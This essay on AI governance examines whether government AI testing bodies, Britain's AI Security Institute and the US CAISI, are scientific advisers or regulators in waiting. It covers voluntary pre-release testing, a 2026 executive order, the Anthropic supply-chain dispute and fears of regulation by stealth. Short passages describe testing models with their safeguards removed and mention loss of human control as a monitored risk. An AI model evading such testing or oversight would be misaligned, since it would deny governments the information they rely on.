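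Information can also prevent bad regulation. If a government learns that AI systems lack a feared ability, it has less reason to restrict them, and if they do have it, officials can write a narrower rule. Skeptics may doubt that legislators would use the information so sensibly. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes California's approach as starting with transparency and building "the evidence base needed for future regulation". Supporters find it reassuring that evidence comes before rules, while skeptics notice that the description assumes that regulation will follow.

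But even if disclosure leads to stricter rules later, that does not make it a strict rule now. Black also warns against using the label "regulation" in place of an argument. Whatever they call disclosure, skeptics still have to show that it does more harm than good, and supporters still have to justify the burden it imposes.

### Which measures are non-regulatory

Hiring experts, planning for emergencies and sharing information between agencies do not count as regulation under either definition, because they require nothing from companies. Governments might later use this capacity to regulate, but they could do the same with almost any competent public body.

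Voluntary testing is not regulation in the ordinary, narrow sense as long as a company can refuse without being punished. The executive order of June 2026 officially kept pre-release access voluntary, but the testing would be voluntary only in name if a company that refused lost government contracts or had to delay its model. The security standards that Winter and Bullock would attach to public contracts are a borderline case, because a company that depends on those contracts has little choice but to meet them.

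Whistleblower protection, reporting requirements and transparency requirements are regulation, though usually a light form of it. It is fair to tell regulation skeptics that these laws contain few or no rules about how to build AI, but misleading to say they aren't regulation. SB 53 goes a little further than disclosure because the state can enforce a company's own safety promises. Audits go further still when the auditor judges whether those promises are good enough. The EU's requirement that companies reduce serious risks is a binding rule on conduct.

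Winter and Bullock write that governments can prepare to regulate "instead of regulating". This is true of the spending they propose, but the legal duties on their list would impose a small amount of regulation now. They would do better to admit this and defend the duties on their merits.

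## Are AI safety institutes science bodies or regulators in waiting?

In Britain and the United States, AI safety institutes carry out voluntary testing of advanced models. They are government bodies that also study the models' risks, usually without power to make or enforce rules. The two institutes are about three years old, and since they were founded both countries have changed governing party and both institutes have changed name. They are the closest thing to a working example of the preparedness agenda, so it matters whether they are scientific bodies or early-stage regulators.

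### Founded to test, not to regulate

The British institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. That November, the government made the taskforce permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions about releasing one.

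Ministers wanted the institute's research to inform Britain's future regulatory framework for AI. They argued that governments could not write effective rules until they understood the technology better. One suggested project was a way to check whether companies were complying with British or foreign rules. The government elected in 2024 promised a law on the most powerful models but has not introduced a bill, so most of that framework does not exist yet.

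The United States announced its own institute in the same week, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency inside the Commerce Department. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) described a body that would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and would give researchers places to run tests. It contained no disclaimer like the British one, but the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later said "we're not a regulatory organization" in a public interview in July 2024, transcribed in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024).

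In remarks published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, described the plan as a combination of voluntary measures and reporting requirements. The institute would work with companies that agreed to cooperate, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would require companies to report. The government abandoned the reporting rule in 2025, leaving only the voluntary measures.

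### What the institutes gained and gave up

Kelly thought that staying out of regulation let her institute move quickly and work with the whole of government. By July 2024, all the leading developers had promised to cooperate with it on testing before release. It also had a consortium of 280 companies, universities and other organisations to advise on its guidance. Its head of safety, Paul Christiano, had helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots to behave as people want.

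It is hard to know how much of this the institutes owed to their lack of power. Leading AI companies had promised the British taskforce priority access to their models before the institute existed. Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Kelly pointed out that a serious accident could hold back the whole industry, and that government agencies know things about weapons and cyberattacks that companies don't. Those reasons would apply to a regulator too. But a company takes a bigger risk when it gives an unreleased model to an office that could ban it, and its lawyers might advise it to hand over only what the law required.

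The political benefit of not being a regulator is easier to see. Sunak's Conservatives created the British institute, and their Labour successors kept it. President Trump revoked the executive order that the American institute had been set up to support, but he kept the institute. A body that could block products would probably have made more enemies, although there is no way to test this.

Neither the UK nor the US institute can compel a company to share a model or stop a release. The UK government acknowledged in 2023 that its institute's research would depend on access that companies chose to give. In the United States, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

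In 2026, the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that CAISI played a marginal role in these decisions. It seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the company took it offline, but its results apparently had little effect on the outcome, which depended on a contest for influence among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI's lack of power did not keep the government from interfering with releases, though regulation skeptics might have expected it to. Officials used other powers, and the office that knew most about the models had little say.

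A lack of legal power does not fully explain CAISI's weakness, because the British institute has no legal power either. But the British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the documents they published with their 2026 models, credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This comparison may be unfair to CAISI because some of its work is classified, but it suggests that an advisory body can have influence if senior officials want its advice.

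### How a voluntary agreement works

The American institute signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company agreed to a framework for giving the institute access to major new models before and after release. Each would also work with the institute on research into measuring and reducing risks. These memoranda of understanding were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so a company that stopped supplying models would face embarrassment but no penalty.

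On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the testing in more detail. The company first gives CAISI access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. A finished model normally refuses to help with an attack, which shows that the safeguards work on that request but not what the model could do for someone who got past them. Evaluators then measure abilities that bear on national security. Specialists from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings so that evaluators can use classified information.

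Finally, CAISI gives its findings to the company, which decides what to do about them. The company can fix the model, add safeguards, delay the release or release the model unchanged. Under the 2024 agreements, the American institute planned to prepare its suggestions with its British counterpart.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some covered advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not report how often companies changed or delayed a model because of an evaluation, which would be a better measure of the programme's value.

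The terms can change. CAISI had renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed a section about the three new agreements from its website without explanation, Transformer reports. The testing seems to have continued, but when an agreement has no statutory basis, outsiders have few ways to find out whether it is still in force or what it now requires.

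### New names, new missions

The British government renamed its institute first, changing the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. The American vice president, JD Vance, had told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. Fortune (2025) observed that Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, spoke in very similar terms when he made the change.

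The institute's stated priorities changed, although Kyle insisted that its work "won't change" and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the beginning. In 2023, the government listed four priorities for early testing: misuse, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. Effects on society included biased outputs, discrimination and damage to democracy. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* later announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office, whose first subjects included the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

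The announcement concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and did not mention loss of control. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) confirmed in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that this subject remained part of the institute's work. He wrote that some risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. Other parts of his department would continue the work on bias. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, including openly released ones.

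The American change came on June 3, 2025, and went further. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI would become the industry's main government contact for testing and would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also examine foreign AI systems for hidden flaws and compare American AI capabilities with those of rivals. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the old institute had issued only voluntary guidance, which did not legally limit anyone.

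| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Testing for misuse in weapons and cyberattacks; attention to risks from the models themselves | Voluntary agreements, testing before release, guidance for companies |
| Dropped or no longer listed | Bias and discrimination | Standards for authenticating AI-generated content |
| Added | Criminal misuse, including child sexual abuse images | Tests of foreign models; comparisons with rival countries; resisting burdensome foreign rules |
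| Power to compel access or stop a release | None before or after | None before or after |

CAISI's last new task is odd for a scientific body. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That might reassure a regulation skeptic, but it gives foreign officials some reason to wonder whether a CAISI report that a model is harmless reflects the tests or U.S. trade policy. Such doubts matter because the value of government testing depends on people trusting the results.

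### Did the new names protect the work?

Observers disagreed about what the American change meant. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described it as a new name for the same core mission and a sign that both parties wanted the work to continue. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, thought it marked a real shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition with other countries.

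The record since then mostly supports MacKenzie on testing. CAISI kept its agreements, added more companies and arranged to test in classified settings. The administration disliked the phrase "AI safety" and might well have closed an office with those words in its name. The new name gave Republicans a way to support a body that a Democratic president had created.

Carvao is right that the priorities changed, and the word "demonstrable" could matter a great deal. Evaluators can already demonstrate that a model finds software flaws, but not that it would escape human control. The concerned want governments to start looking for signs of loss of control before anyone can demonstrate it. If CAISI's leaders read the word strictly, the institute would give early warning mainly of dangers that people already recognise. The British institute avoids this problem because Kyle's letter named future risks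 as part of its work.

The new missions also changed who has reason to support the institutes. The British institute was originally going to study discrimination as well as catastrophe, which gave both of the camps that Arnold and Toner hoped to unite in 2024 a reason to back it. People who mainly worry about discrimination now have less reason to defend it, while risk skeptics have more, since they can want the government to study hacking and child abuse without believing in superintelligence. This change in their coalition may make the institutes politically safer.

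White House interference has probably harmed CAISI more than its name has. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became head of CAISI, partly out of hostility towards Anthropic. In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Officials can still read the reports, but outside experts can no longer check the methods, and Congress and the public lose much of the information they need to judge whether regulation is necessary.

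### Budgets and the bill in Congress

CAISI is also very small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and it can spend half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund this year, which brings its total to about $15 million, according to Transformer. The British institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. If that comparison uses the $15 million figure, the British budget is a little under $90 million, close to the $84 million that Watney estimates CAISI needs.

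Watney and Transformer are not entirely independent sources, because Watney works for Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder. But the Republican sponsor of the CAISI bill agrees with them that CAISI needs far more money.

Representative Jay Obernolte of California sponsored the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put CAISI into law and make it harder for a later administration to close it or change its purpose. The text that the House Science Committee (2026) considered would give the body its third name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and keep the initials. The committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

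The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money in separate laws. Even if it provided the full amount, CAISI would have about a third more than it has now and less than a quarter of Watney's figure. All six years of funding would cover about sixteen months of the British institute's apparent current budget.

Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, but Roll Call reports that he withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on how many critical technical experts CAISI could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher budget but did not want to endanger the bill. Two people familiar with the talks instead told Transformer that a House rule, which currently prevents such bills from authorising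 more than $20 million, stopped the larger sums before anyone formally introduced an amendment. That doesn't quite fit Roll Call's account of the meeting, though the result is the same in both.

The bill has five Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a tracking page from the American Institute of Physics, lists the committee's approval as the latest action, with no vote in the full House.

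A unanimous vote is good evidence that support for a testing body crosses party lines, but weaker evidence of how much either party wants one, because members could vote for it without approving a large budget or giving it any authority over companies. The agreement on CAISI therefore falls far short of support for the almost unlimited spending that Winter and Bullock recommend.

Even if a law established CAISI and listed its duties, the White House could still ignore its advice. Unless the law also protected the director's job and the right to publish, CAISI could lose another director after four days or have to withhold its next report.

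### Proposals for a stronger CAISI

Some legislators want to give CAISI authority as well as money. In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a draft of a much broader AI law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). According to Transformer, the draft would authorise $100 million for CAISI and move it out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department. CAISI would license and supervise private organisations that audit AI models. The leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations.

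This would make CAISI a regulator of auditors. It still could not stop a developer from releasing a model, even after an audit with terrible results. But CAISI would decide who was qualified to audit, which would give it a large influence on what counts as a competent audit. It would begin to set standards as well as gather information. It might also gain some indirect power over developers. If only a few organisations qualified for a licence, suspending one auditor's licence could leave its clients unable to comply with the law until they found another auditor.

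Regulation skeptics could find licensing auditors more acceptable than licensing AI itself, because it resembles Ball's proposal for competing private regulators. CAISI is an obvious candidate to license the auditors because it already employs people who know how to test models.

Licensing auditors could make it harder for CAISI to test models, however. Developers now give CAISI models without safeguards because it has no power over them. They might share less if CAISI also decided whether their auditors were strict enough. Congress could give the licensing to a separate office, but the two offices would then compete for the few experts willing to accept a government salary.

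The larger draft has almost no chance of passing in this Congress, mainly because it would override more state AI law than most Democrats will accept. Obernolte and Trahan have since turned one part of it into a separate bill that would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

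The AI Security and Innovation Act is much more cautious. It would order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more money and authority. Transformer's sources say some committee members have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and may not always put safety first. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with national security work. The War Department knows about military uses of AI, but after its dispute with Anthropic, a move there might make companies less willing to share their models.

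Bullock agrees with Watney that a shock could change policy quickly, and told Transformer that there might then be sudden interest in "beefing up CAISI". If he is right, the study may matter more than the $20 million a year, because legislators in a hurry would already have a finished plan for new powers.

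## How could readiness turn into regulation by stealth?

A regulation skeptic may be alarmed by a ready-made plan for a stronger CAISI, because frightened legislators are more likely to regulate if somebody has already drafted the powers and hired the staff.

### The skeptics' case

Adam Thierer made an early version of the argument in October 2023, on the day President Biden issued his executive order on AI. In the R Street Institute's *White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage*, he did not object to federal agencies consulting NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies. But he feared that agencies would gradually turn it into a "back-door regulatory regime", and he thought this would be easier because Congress had not acted on AI.

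Pirate Wires' *America is Sleepwalking Into a Permanent DEI Bureaucracy That Regulates AI* begins the same story with a 2021 law that required NIST to write such a framework, and calls that law "anodyne, even positive". The R Street Institute's *Welcome to the Techlash* complains that a bill to create AI standards and evaluation tools would in practice have written Biden's approach into law. A skeptic could make a similar complaint about the CAISI bill now before the House.

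Dean Ball is more worried about rules that come too early. In an interview that Wiblin recorded in September 2025, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90%, so he is not a risk skeptic. He objects that "regulation invites path dependency", so early choices are hard to undo. Legislators might prepare for rogue AI when the real problem was a few companies with too much power. They might base the law on computing thresholds that become outdated, or assign oversight to bodies that AI interests had captured. They might also cripple openly released models, which Ball thinks could help keep power dispersed. He admits he may be wrong about open models, and says people don't yet know enough about the technology to govern it.

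Together, these arguments make a strong objection that doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. Each step can look sensible to the people who take it, Congress may never vote on the final result, and path dependency makes it hard to go back. A skeptic can believe that Winter and Bullock sincerely want to avoid overregulation and still expect their agenda to produce it.

Yet these skeptics accept a good deal of preparation. Ball supported SB 53 after opposing SB 1047. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), he and Kevin Frazier argued that the administration had no authority to make companies submit models for vetting, and proposed a voluntary route through CAISI and the government's cybersecurity agency instead. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, praised CAISI's voluntary testing as an "early alert system" in *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington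 Examiner, 2026). They object to what officials might later do with the capacity, so it matters how readiness would turn into regulation.

### How advice becomes an obligation

Officials may look for ways to use whatever powers they have. A tester who finds a dangerous ability and can only write a memo about it will probably want to do more. The public is also likely to blame officials for failing to prevent a disaster, but not for delaying a useful product. Vague instructions make it easier for a programme to grow. David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance complained in *A Safety-Obsessed White House Threatens AI's American Future* (RealClearMarkets, 2026) that the June 2026 executive order on testing did not specify which models it covered or how officials should judge them. The James Madison Institute worries that the government might begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons,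 and that a later administration might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

Emergencies can speed up the shift from readiness to regulation. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the US government takes on new powers in a war or depression and gives up only some of them afterwards, so its power grows with each crisis. He called this a ratchet and attributed much of it to changes in belief, because people who have lived with a power come to think of it as normal.

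One example is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed for the Korean War and has since renewed more than fifty times. In testimony to Congress, Thierer said that Biden's use of it for AI reporting turned a law meant to encourage production into one for restraining innovation, and noted that twenty state attorneys general had made a similar complaint. But such powers can also lapse. Congress let four of the Act's seven original parts expire in 1953, including the power to control wages and prices, and the AI reporting rule ended with Biden's order.

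Voluntary standards can become compulsory without an emergency. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is the best-documented case, and Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, sets out the steps:

- NIST published the framework in 2014 as guidance for private companies that run critical infrastructure, and Congress passed a law that year which kept it voluntary.
- In 2016, officials reorganised the yearly security audits of federal agencies around the framework, with no new law or executive order.
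- In 2017, the president told agencies to use it. They had 90 days to report on how they were doing so, and those that did badly risked cuts to their technology budgets.
- Government contractors then had to follow parts of it, and other companies began to treat it as the normal approach.
- Ohio, Utah and several other states gave organisations that followed recognised standards, such as the framework, a defence against lawsuits over data breaches.

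The framework is still generally voluntary for private infrastructure companies. It became compulsory mainly where the government was the employer or the customer. Liu contrasts it with the Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, voluntary principles from 2012 that the administration openly hoped to make law. Industry called the 2015 draft bill excessive, privacy campaigners said it was full of loopholes, and nobody in Congress would sponsor it. The principles stayed voluntary because the government had no budget or contract it could use to impose them on companies such as Facebook.

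AI is closer to the cybersecurity case, because leading AI companies want federal contracts. Liu sees this as an opportunity and recommends designing a path from the voluntary testing order to enforceable law. Thierer warned of something close to this in 2023, when he wrote that officials might use federal purchasing to regulate AI indirectly. Liu's plan is good evidence that some supporters of voluntary measures see them as a first stage, though it isn't stealthy, since it was published on a think tank's website.

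Courts can also make a voluntary standard effectively mandatory. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. No law required radios, and most owners did not yet supply them. A judge might similarly decide that a careful AI company would have followed CAISI's testing guidance, even if the guidance was explicitly voluntary.

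Officials can also pressure a company informally. McGarry points to financial services, where regulators' guidance often contains what he calls a veiled command. If a bank ignores its supervisor's suggestion and its next application fails, it may never learn whether that was the reason. An AI company that sells to the government is in much the same position if it declines to submit a model. Informal pressure is harder to challenge in court than a formal rule because there is no written order to contest.

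Finally, large companies may capture the process. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout warned that a voluntary review built around classified tests could become a gatekeeping system that favours incumbents. A company with security-cleared staff and years of contact with the testers would know roughly what to expect, while a startup might not. But capture can also reduce regulation. Companies that influenced an agency would presumably resist rules that hurt them, which might leave the biggest developers with too little oversight and their smaller rivals with too much.

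### Two bodies that began by investigating

The US government has turned a laboratory into a regulator before. The Department of Agriculture's chemistry division, founded in 1862 and renamed the Bureau of Chemistry in 1901, analysed soil, fertiliser and food. Harvey Wiley, its chief chemist from 1883, published studies of adulterated food. In 1902 he began feeding preservatives such as borax to young volunteers, whom the newspapers called the Poison Squad. He also campaigned for a national food law, with support from women's clubs and some manufacturers, including Heinz, which expected to benefit because its competitors would find the rules harder to meet.

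The law passed in 1906 and required the Bureau to examine samples of food and drugs. The Secretary of Agriculture reported violations to federal prosecutors. In 1927, Congress moved the Bureau's enforcement work into a new agency, which became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1930. Companies still did not have to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress began requiring proof of safety in 1938, after a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide had killed about 100 people. It added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in other countries.

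Opponents of AI licensing mention the FDA more often than any other agency, and its history supports several of their claims. Wiley, an ambitious scientist, used his laboratory's findings to argue for a law, the laboratory got the job of enforcing it, a large company helped, and later disasters led to stricter rules. But little of this happened by stealth. Members of Congress had been proposing food and drug laws for about 25 years before one passed, and the later laws were public responses to deaths. Congress might well have regulated food without Wiley's research, but it would have known less about which additives were dangerous.

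The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) developed very differently. Congress created it in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. It investigates accidents, identifies their probable cause and recommends changes. It can demand evidence, and aircraft operators must notify it of accidents, but it can't order airlines to change how they train pilots or maintain aircraft. After almost sixty years, it still doesn't write safety rules for the industries it investigates. But it has a great deal of influence. The Secretary of Transportation has to answer its recommendations within 90 days, and agencies and companies accept most of them.

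The most important difference is probably that American aviation already had a regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When an investigation showed the need for a rule, Congress didn't have to ask the NTSB to write it. Congress separated the two bodies partly so that investigators could criticise the regulator freely. In 1906 there was no national food regulator, and the Bureau of Chemistry already had the chemists that one would need.

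On this point, CAISI looks more like the Bureau of Chemistry. No federal agency regulates the development of frontier models, and if Congress wanted one to, CAISI would already have many of the necessary experts. The surest way to keep CAISI an investigator might be to give rule-making to another agency, but most regulation skeptics don't want any agency to have it. Thierer prefers to use existing agencies, each in its own field, which is a partial answer. The FDA can regulate AI in medical devices and the FAA can regulate it in aircraft, but neither is responsible for a general-purpose model that can hack into a bank.

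Two cases can show that both paths are possible, but not how common each is. The skeptic in the worked example should withdraw support if the risk of a slide exceeds about 3.3%, and two cases aren't enough to determine whether it does.

### Winter and Bullock's replies

Winter and Bullock anticipate the objection that regulators who are given a hammer may "hallucinate nails", or see a need for regulation where there is none. They call the concern legitimate but think it would be short-sighted to prevent overregulation by keeping regulators incompetent. They would rely instead on oversight by elected officials, which in the United States means Congress and the White House. They also argue that their measures don't lend themselves to abuse, because hiring experts or testing models gives an agency little power over anyone.

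They also consider a more sinister version of the objection, in which a government uses its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its enemies. Because of this risk, they leave wider emergency powers off their list, although many people who worry about catastrophic AI have wanted the executive to be able to act quickly. They suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Officials could develop tests for this, and legislators could then ban the government from using systems that fail.

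The reply is convincing for some measures. An agency that is very good at testing models can protect the public without gaining much ability to threaten it. But the skeptics' argument is about a sequence of measures, and Winter and Bullock mostly defend them one at a time. Their list contains two sequences, from disclosure rules to audits and from voluntary security standards to conditions on federal contracts. Winter and Bullock are open about both, and both may be good policy. But a skeptic who objects to voluntary standards becoming compulsory can point to the second sequence in the proposal itself.

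Their reliance on oversight is also weak when the pressure comes from the White House, which can restrain an overzealous agency but not itself. In 2026, the strongest pressure on AI companies came from the White House and cabinet departments.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Winter and Bullock cite the best-known example, a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic rejected a contract term because it feared the military might use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

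Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California ruled for the company in August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department under the other law, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought the way Anthropic trained its Claude models could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the models after delivery.

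The department may therefore keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

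The dispute shows that Winter and Bullock achieve little by leaving emergency powers off their list. Congress passed both laws before today's AI models existed, and neither concerns testing or disclosure. An administration that wants to punish an AI company can already do so. This weakens the claim that preparedness would create the danger, since officials acted without a well-funded CAISI or a reporting law.

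But better information could make such powers easier to use. The appeals court's majority relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. Several supporters of preparedness want companies to publish this kind of information about how they want their models to behave. A regulation skeptic could reasonably worry that a hostile official might use these disclosures against the companies.

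### Safeguards

The most obvious protection against the ratchet is a sunset clause, which makes a power expire unless legislators renew it. The Defense Production Act's wage and price controls expired this way in 1953, though Congress has often renewed what remains of the act. Sunsets suit coercive powers better than they suit testing, because testers will hesitate to leave well-paid jobs at AI companies for an office that may close in three years. It would be perverse to lose their expertise while the emergency powers survived.

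An explicit ban on licensing offers limited protection. The June 2026 order contains one, yet the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from opposite ends of politics, both say that the government ended up with licensing anyway. A later president could also delete the ban. Congress could make it permanent, but a company would still be vulnerable if officials could punish it through export controls or contracts. A stronger law would forbid any agency to penalise a company for declining a voluntary test, though it would be hard to prove why a company had lost a contract.

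Separating testers from enforcers has the best historical record, thanks to the NTSB. Congress also barred people from using the board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies have less reason to fear cooperating with it. CAISI could have similar protection. But Transformer reports that CAISI had only a marginal role in the decision to block Anthropic's models, which suggests that separation can go too far. Congress could require any agency that restricts a model to publish CAISI's findings, with secrets removed, and explain how they support the restriction.

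In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) argues that the present informal process is in some ways worse than an FDA for AI, which he also opposes. The FDA at least works under a statute that defines its powers, and it has to give reasons that companies can contest. He therefore asks Congress to create a legal process limited to significant risks, with public standards and checks on the regulators. Because Londoño is a regulation skeptic, his request suggests that some skeptics would accept a narrow formal power in exchange for an end to informal ones.

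Such a law would depend on courts enforcing its procedures. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court found that the Department of War had skipped steps the law required before excluding a supplier, but called this a harmless error and let the exclusion stand. For procedural safeguards to reassure anyone, the law may have to state that a restriction imposed without them is void. Legislators would then have to decide whether to make an exception for emergencies. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that what the department did to Anthropic is exactly what people might want a government to do quickly if the danger were real.

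## Did voluntary testing in the United States become licensing in 2026?

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that provided for voluntary testing of AI models and expressly disclaimed licensing. Ten days later, his administration forced one of the most capable models off the market, and later that month a second company limited a release at the government's request. These events are a strong example for regulation skeptics of preparation turning into regulation, but only if the testing programme gave officials the power they used. In that case, the change took weeks, whereas with NIST's cybersecurity framework it took years.

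### The cancelled signing

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had found thousands of software flaws. It shared the model with selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. The administration blocked an expansion of the programme on April 30, according to the law firm Jones Walker, before there was any executive order on testing.

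The White House then drafted an order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how it invited the heads of the leading AI companies to a signing ceremony in May and cancelled about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, had phoned the president that morning and reportedly told him that people in the industry feared voluntary review could become licensing in practice and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. His own supporters were divided, since Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had just asked him to make testing mandatory.

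Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the draft was about as mild as an order on frontier AI could be. They conceded that a voluntary programme can become mandatory later and can favour some companies over others, but they thought dropping the order would be worse. Officials would still get access to models, but through private arrangements without stable rules, and the White House would have to improvise under pressure when a serious threat arrived, which they called "a recipe for overreach".

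Trump signed the order on June 2. Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text was nearly identical to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes. Officials would have up to 30 days of early access to a model instead of 90, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The order also adds the Commerce Department to the list of agencies to consult.

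### What the June order provides

Much of the order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the government's own defences. Agencies had to strengthen their networks, expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists and set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate the repair of software flaws. All of these steps would fit easily on the lists of preparedness measures.

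Section 3 deals with new models. It gave several agencies 60 days to work out a procedure with these steps:

- The agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
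- If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The section ends with the disclaimer. Nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3. The order's general provisions preserve any power an agency already has under another law, so the Commerce Department kept its full authority over exports.

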